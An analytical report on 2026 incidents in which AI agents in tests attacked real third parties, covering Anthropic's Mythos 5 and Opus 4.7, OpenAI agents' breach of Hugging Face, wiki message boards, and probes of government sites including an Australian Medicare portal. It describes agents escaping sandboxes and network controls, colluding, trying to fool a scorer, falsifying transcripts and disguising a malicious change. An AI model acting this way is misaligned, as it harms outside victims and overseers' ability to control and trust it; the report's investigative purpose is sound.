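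CyberScoop reports that a private security tester also found its models exploiting real systems on the internet. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports another incident, involving Meta's model Muse Spark, and links it to weaknesses in test environments and access controls. METR (2026), however, reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

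### Wrong target or ignored warnings

These incidents can be read as set-up errors, in which the models did what the testers asked but to the wrong target, or as cases where the models had signs that the target was real and attacked anyway. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model in a test). By the end of August, it blamed both its operational security and the models' behaviour.

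In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. After this change, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still followed the July interpretation, arguing that the environment had accidentally misled the model and the model had believed it.

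The readings lead to different predictions. If a model is only mistaken about its target, clear signs of the mistake should make it stop. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts, with edited evidence, and counting how often they carried on.

Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because of its name and because the model could reach it. In replays, the model acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. These results support the wrong-target reading, since the model's mistake about permission seems to have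 caused the attack. The mistake was careless, though, because the model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays, and whenever researchers asked who had granted it, the model answered that nobody had.

The early Opus 4.6 case is the best example of a set-up error. After losing its target, the model tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it from quitting. The model was still partly to blame, because its reasoning text includes no doubts about whether it was allowed to enter the machines it found. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

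In July, Anthropic listed the internal research model's decision to stop among several reasons for "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and further safety training could overcome this type of risk. By September, researchers had replayed the run from that moment and found that the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty helped much more. With them, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

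**Mythos 5** provides the strongest evidence for the second reading. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had described 72% as part of the simulation and clearly recognised only about 1% as real. The comparison is not quite even, because the copies were asked directly, but a gap this large is hard to explain by an inability to recognise the signs.

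Anthropic also added signs that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it continued about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route. The model therefore took some account of whether a target was real, but it needed proof of this before it would stop. A careful tester would instead confirm that they were allowed to attack the target before starting.

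A reminder of the task's limits had a similarly fragile effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in its context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed. Anthropic suspects that a model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun.

The AISI incident supports both readings. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet records. But according to Kumari, AISI's follow-up in October found that Mythos 5 continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, often while acknowledging that it might do harm. That result is worse than Anthropic's, in which an unambiguous statement had mostly been enough to stop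 the model.

Comparing models is the most direct way to separate the two causes, because the set-up stays the same. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it held back about 23% of the time, while eight other Claude models held back roughly 53% to 100% of the time. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A set-up error alone would not produce such differences. The comparisons are limited because the other models were continuing a transcript they had not written, and for only one turn in the PyPI case.

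Both the set-up and the model were root causes. A sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's incidents whatever the model did, and a more cautious model would probably have prevented the PyPI attack even with internet access.

### Where the behaviour came from

Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training, but it identified a decision that it now calls a mistake. It had trained one version of the model on exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible, and a second version without those exercises and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its safety scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the exercises that reward accepting failure averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point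 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

This makes the behaviour look like excessive persistence, and the four Anthropic transcripts support that view. The company found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The AISI agent did deceive people and disguise its posts, but it did so to carry out the exercise. In August AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

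It remains uncertain whether Mythos 5 was sincere when it called its environment simulated. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the model registered it as real. The tool's output can contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

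### What the disclosers control

Anthropic has published only one transcript from its four incidents, that of the Mythos 5 run. It withheld others to protect the organisations affected, which is reasonable, but it means outsiders can check its account of the PyPI attack and not its account of the Opus 4.7 incident. AISI's account has some outside confirmation, because GitHub verified that the agents had broken its terms of service.

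Anthropic also chooses what to mention. In July, it reported that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to a database. Its September assessment added that the model had downloaded every user's email address, read users' chat histories and deleted a user's account. The later account is more credible partly because it is less flattering. It also concludes that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, generally behave better, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But it also reports that in replays of the internal model's run, Opus 5 held back less often than the internal model did.

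All these models ran without safeguards that customers' versions have. According to Anthropic's tests, the classifiers on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of what a customer's agent would do. Anthropic also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. There is some reason to doubt this, because in the company's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs on coding tasks unrelated to security.

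Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. AISI also plans a METR review. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes a broader arrangement in October, under which METR will publish analyses of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can require METR to redact information in categories fixed in advance, such as user data, legal matters and the design of its models.

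## The Hugging Face breach as examined by several parties

METR had already investigated one such case, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research each published findings, so readers can check the accounts against each other.

### From the test to the reports

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified software flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and on an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had switched off its classifiers for the test.

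OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents began to leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and on 8 July some of them got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On 11 July they reached its production systems, which serve real users, and remained there until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

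In that time the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a group of connected servers and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, part of it encrypted, into public repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a statement that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

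Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model powered the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

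OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, which agents were still attacking, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face.

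The breach was linked to OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. This is unusually strong evidence for an attribution, because the companies at the source and the target of the attack had both found the same traces. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

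### Why the starting dates differ

Some accounts date the incident from 8 July and others from 11 July. Both dates are correct, but they mark different events.

| Time in July (UTC) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 7th, about 21:00 | The first agents in the investigators' transcripts start work | Transcripts |
| 8th, 00:06 | An agent reaches the public internet | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| 8th, about 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board | Transcripts |
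| 9th, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11th, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production machine first gives up internal data | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| 13th, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face's reconstruction |

Hugging Face's dates come from its later technical timeline, which skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline starts two days before the agents entered the company's production systems, probably because the investigators worked from the agents' logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a staging post.

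The timelines differ in some details. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered a command that an agent ran at 04:01 on 9 July with full control of an outside sandbox. OpenAI puts the first confirmed full control of such a sandbox at 11:34. If both accounts refer to the same machine, their times differ by more than seven hours.

The exposure of Hugging Face's systems should be counted from 11 July, but the period in which OpenAI could have noticed the problem began before 8 July.

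### Missed warnings and impossible tasks

Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving one another notes since May. On 26 May, some of them used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On 27 June, another alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, and the next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. It says its incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

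Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. That description is fair, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. The decision to resume testing was a root cause of the breach, even though OpenAI believed it had closed the gap.

Another cause was that some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw cannot be exploited in the required way. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library found a way to copy the hidden original and was rewarded for the result. During one of the research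 model's training runs, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not meant to touch.

### What each party could examine

OpenAI allowed two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher to study the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits.

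| Party | What it could examine | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems and the agents' logs from a staging machine | The agents' instructions and reasoning, and the identity of their operator |
| OpenAI | Its infrastructure, transcripts and training runs | Distance from its own mistakes |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | The research model itself and direct access to OpenAI's systems |

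These differences explain why the published figures differ. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 attacker actions. Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files that agents sent to each other, most of which did not involve Hugging Face. The board held about 1.2 million entries. The great majority were fragments of about 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack, counting those that only did preparatory work such as searching for Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than a few per cent took part. Agents that never found the board were very unlikely to join, but most that found it did, including over 90% of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began.

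A few agents mattered far more than the rest. One of them found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and first extracted internal data the next morning. Another was the first to run commands on a production machine, then became one of the attack's main coordinators. About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two August reports conflict on one detail. OpenAI says the agent found 14 user credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing their own, so neither party had adjusted its figure to match the other's.

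### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI first said that the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In its August report, it said more specifically that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The datasets taken from Hugging Face seemed to support this, since they appeared to include solutions. But Dubach notes that an edit, apparently by Hugging Face, later replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

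Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be checked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. However, they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned in the intended way. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to fool this scorer, and they hoped to find records of other test runs on Hugging Face that would show how it worked.

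The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI did not check how they had obtained their flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

To measure motives, the investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or earlier runs, and 66 in infrastructure or credentials. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier runs for roughly 30%.

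These percentages are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent could want the record of an earlier run to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had judged it. The agents already had the flags, which is better evidence for the investigators' conclusion. A stolen solution might still have helped with a solvable task, but many agents were confident that their tasks could not be solved.

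Both explanations describe cheating, and OpenAI's report also mentions attempts to trick the evaluator. If the agents were trying to get solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would have removed the reason for the attack. If they were trying to understand the scorer, OpenAI would have done better to remove the impossible tasks or tell the agents how scoring worked.

Neither explanation fully explains the behaviour, because some agents carried out experiments that were likely to end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. One agent agreed to such an experiment after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". OpenAI suspects that the agents cooperated because training had rewarded them for working together through an official tool.

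### What reasoning text can prove about motive

The reasoning text a model writes before it acts is good evidence of what it took into account. The transcripts contradict Fortune's July report that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found such statements in several runs, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of the task.

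A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the second agent obeyed. It is odd that agents took this scruple seriously during a break-in, but it shows that ethical considerations could still change what they did.

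Reasoning text is weaker evidence of why an agent acted, because a model can write a reason that had little to do with its choice. In this case, many agents did not have a clear idea of how the attack would help them and wrote only that they might find something useful.

The investigators searched for reasoning about how to avoid detection by people and found very little, though they found plenty about automated checks. This does not show that the agents had no wish to deceive people, because they may not have written it down. Their actions are at least partial evidence of such a wish. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics, which would have misled any employee who read it, whatever the agent intended.

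One reason to think the reasoning text was fairly candid is that a search found no attempts by the agents to manipulate it, even though they put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions. Some agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. The investigators do not know why.

Researchers could test the suspected motive directly by changing it and observing whether the agents' behaviour changed, much as Anthropic changed the evidence in its replays. They could tell the agents that nobody would check how they had obtained their flags. If the agents then did not attack Hugging Face, this would strongly support the explanation based on the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the model that had driven the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. In a different experiment, OpenAI found that models attacked infrastructure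 up to 100 times less often, or even more rarely, when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This preliminary result suggests that the set-up had a large effect, but it does not establish the agents' motive.

### An accident that looked like an attack

Until 20 July, Hugging Face had good reason to treat the breach as a crime. Somebody had stolen its credentials, spread through its servers and copied its private code. A criminal gang or a state using an AI agent could have left the same traces. The company could establish from its logs that the intrusion had happened, and the thousands of small, rapid steps suggested an agent, but it could not tell from the logs who was running the agent or why.

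Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A spy would also avoid breaking things, so this behaviour was weak evidence of where the agent came from. The name of OpenAI's server was a stronger clue, but it could not alone show that OpenAI's own test was the source, because an intruder could have been misusing OpenAI's machines.

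When OpenAI came forward, the case changed from apparent misuse to unintended behaviour, although the victim's logs had not changed. The new classification no longer depends only on OpenAI's word, because Wijk and colleagues confirmed that the agents' instructions had limited them to the specified flaw and had warned that other methods would fail. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had accepted the explanation much earlier. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him on 21 July as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

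Schneier writes that the breach would be an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He also asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris Worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. The hypothetical about a Chinese company shows how much the innocent explanation depends on trust in the company offering it, though it does not show that the breach was deliberate. A less trusted operator would have to let outsiders read its transcripts before many people believed the same explanation, and a real attacker could claim that a test had gone wrong.

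If nobody has claimed the agent behind an intrusion, its intent should stay unclassified. Otherwise, a count of AI attacks may include tests that accidentally reached outside systems. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a real possibility, since two of the organisations its models entered had not noticed anything.

The breach also partly resembled hijacking, because agents took on assignments that other agents had posted on the board and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI names these messages among the causes. But OpenAI's own agents wrote them and no outside attacker was steering those agents, so the case still counts as unintended behaviour.

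### What remained unverified

Wijk and colleagues investigated a narrow set of questions. They agreed with OpenAI to study the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of their material dates from 7 July or later. They did not assess how far the agents had penetrated either company, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

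OpenAI supplied all the data, and the first sets were far from complete. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. They said so in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back to study a larger set. This time they took 100 random messages from the board and found the likely author of 99 in their transcripts. They now believe they have a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

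At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified entries, in which the recorded command is not the one that ran or the recorded output is not genuine. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out more convincing forgeries. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. An agent could have altered or deleted messages, though the investigators think this unlikely.

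The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, its summary of the malicious change labelled as diagnostics did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

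OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrase much of it. They state that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They wanted companies to stay willing to invite outsiders, and they admit that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

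At around 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process shut them down, but they do not know what it was, or whether the agents would otherwise have found a way to fool the scorer.

Information about the extent of the damage comes only from the companies involved and the specialists they hired. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and according to Dubach, outside forensic specialists supported Hugging Face's work. OpenAI has reported that the agents used accounts on other companies' services. The METR and Redwood team did not examine whether the agents had attacked anyone else for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face.

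## Traces found by outsiders and documents released by governments

OpenAI's agents had also been active on many websites unrelated to Hugging Face, and outsiders described some of this activity publicly before OpenAI did. An agent that uses a public website can leave posts, account names and network addresses, and some sites publish these records. The records show what the agent sent and when, but not its instructions or reasoning text.

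### A message board on a German wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective and three other researchers published on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most were on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

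The agents were apparently working on timed research questions that came in several rounds. From the second round on, an agent might have only about a minute to answer. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a posted answer was very useful to them. The researchers believe OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it.

According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), the agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, succeeded on DSEWiki on 24 May and began exchanging answers on a large scale on 16 June. They made around 13,000 edits over the next seven days. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, some agents created backup pages with names starting with "ZZZ".

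The known harm was small, mainly a volunteer site full of unwanted pages that somebody had to clear. Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, considered some of the agents' activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

### Linking the posts to OpenAI

The agents' names were the most obvious clue. The agents used more than 3,700 names, and Mint reports that about half of them chose one that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone could use such a name.

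Network addresses are harder to fake, and about 98.5% of the edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses to train and run its models. A tool that OpenAI's models use to open web pages usually requested the same page within minutes of an edit. However, Azure has many customers, and another company running OpenAI's models there could have left the same traces.

The researchers thought it unlikely that an outside customer had run the agents. Thousands of them had run over six weeks, which would have been expensive, and their tasks resembled artificial exercises for training or testing a model. OpenAI's safeguards for customers would also probably have blocked at least one of the things the agents tried.

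The best clue was that, from 21 June, the wiki had visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI in San Francisco. On 22 June the agents stopped posting, apart from a few edits in early July. The visits suggest that OpenAI's staff knew about the posts, and the timing suggests that they were able to stop the agents.

OpenAI told Reuters that it would not comment on the findings before publication because the news agency and the researchers had refused to let it see the report. It later confirmed that the agents were its own, as Cable, Chiu and colleagues note in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026). The researchers had therefore inferred correctly, but they had thousands of posts to work from, many signed with OpenAI's name. The same method is less reliable when an agent has left only a few requests.

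Accounts differ on what OpenAI did with its knowledge. Digital Trends' *Another can of worms opens about AI agents going rogue* cites people familiar with the matter who said some of the company's investigators wanted a broader inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI told Reuters that claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. The staff visits began about three weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, although the researchers think a different group of agents carried out that attack. The August reports by OpenAI and METR on the breach do not explicitly mention the wiki.

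### The search for other sites

After the researchers published their data, other people could search for the same traces elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and was sharing more sites within hours. According to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), six independent investigations found such activity on more than ten previously undisclosed websites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI alone counted 18 that agents had used between May and July.

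These investigators looked for identical usernames and strings of data, similar messages, and Azure addresses. Anyone could have imitated the agents' style since 4 September, but a post that a site recorded in June could not be a copy of a report from September. Such a search finds only agents that resemble known ones, so its count of sites is a minimum.

Most of these agents were using the sites to communicate, which Reuters compares to spam. In a different case, Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents had used other people's exposed credentials to retrieve data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The site exists to publish those statistics, so the agents probably learned nothing secret.

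### Probes of public data services

Cable and colleagues, writing for the AI research lab Transluce, found evidence of attempted break-ins in the records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes many of the results. In a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), they added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Together the reports describe attempts against five organisations.

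| Target | Date in 2026 | Evidence linking the agents to OpenAI | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link to the wiki agents | No sign of success |
| Data USA, a public data service | 28 May | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents | No sign of success |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution | Apparently failed |
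| US Department of Education | 17 June | A tag beginning with "oai" in more than 10,000 requests | Failed, and the department saw no impact |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents | No sign of success |

The agents were apparently looking for ordinary information, such as school statistics and Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues conclude that the agents turned to hacking when other ways of getting the data failed. This weakens the argument that such behaviour is confined to security tests, although the agents were probably running on internal models without the safeguards applied to customer versions.

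In the Department of Education case, agents sent the department's website more than 200,000 requests. The values in them match a question from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark that Google published. The question is which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Any developer could use this benchmark, so the match identifies the task but not the company. The "oai" tag points to OpenAI, but anyone could have written the tag. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that OpenAI was still investigating the incident.

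The attribution is weakest for the Canadian case. The agents used the same archive and searched as persistently for obscure data, but other companies' agents also misuse public websites. For example, Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

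The earliest traces are also uncertain. Cable and colleagues found agents using urlquery.net to look for Thai drug-enforcement statistics on 6 March, about two months before the activity on the wiki. Thousands of similar requests followed from mid-April, then collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. They also found simpler searches from November 2025, but are less confident that the same agents made them. This sequence could mean that training gradually taught the agents to get around limits on their access, but public traces cannot confirm this because they do not show which model made each request or what its training had rewarded.

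Public traces can also miss successful break-ins. The service's users can keep their scans private, and agents could have used other routes. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal that was not among the targets in Transluce's reports.

### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs an online portal of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November 2026, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about a breach of the portal. Senator Fatima Payman had requested them. Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, used the documents to reconstruct what happened.

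| Date and local time (AEST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | An OpenAI agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 14 September | They begin to check whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, rate the impact as low and take the portal offline |
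| 17 September | The agency briefs the minister's senior advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States at the time.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. The attempts that Cable and colleagues found at the Institute were probably later ones, perhaps by a different agent, because they date them to 20–21 June, after the Medicare breach. Cable and colleagues themselves thought these attempts probably overlapped with the events the government announced.

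According to OpenAI's email, the model read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the agent had reached both public and non-public files. The known harm was the time the portal spent offline and the work of investigating and repairing it.

The documents are good evidence of when each party told the other about the breach. They also independently confirm that the portal had a flaw, because the agency's penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) helped verify it. They do not independently establish everything the agent did.

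OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had "found no evidence" of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. A briefing for the minister on 18 September made a similar statement about patient records and personal information. But the agency's staff were still checking their logs that day to see whether the model had done more than OpenAI had reported, so the briefing adds little to OpenAI's own assurance.

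Australian officials said that the portal held only statistics, which is a better reason to believe that no patient records were exposed. The agent might still have moved from the portal into other systems, but the government said that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised. As the organisation that suffered the breach, the government has an interest in reassuring patients, but it could also examine its own systems.

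It is unclear **when OpenAI first learned of the Medicare breach**. It knew by 12 August at the latest, because its security team had recorded the incident by then. Its staff had apparently found the wiki on 21 June, two days after the breach, but they could have learned from it that the agents were cooperating without learning about the portal. Even if OpenAI learned of the breach only on 12 August, it took another four weeks to notify the agency.

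Services Australia added to the delay. OpenAI had described the event as a "security vulnerability" in an email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency then spent several days checking the flaw, which was a sensible response to a possible weakness, but OpenAI had also reported that somebody had already used the flaw.

In a message on 18 September, the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". A victim can have legitimate reasons to keep a flaw quiet until it is repaired, but the exchange shows that it may also want to control when the public hears of an incident. Its silence is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, the day Transluce published its first report.

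### OpenAI's search of its own records

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing what the documents call "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had used "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developer did not want, to solve hard tasks. This led it to look for other unwanted activity besides break-ins.

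Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review began with the period of the Hugging Face breach and is working backwards month by month. OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties by 25 September. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the number had passed 100 a week later and that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data.

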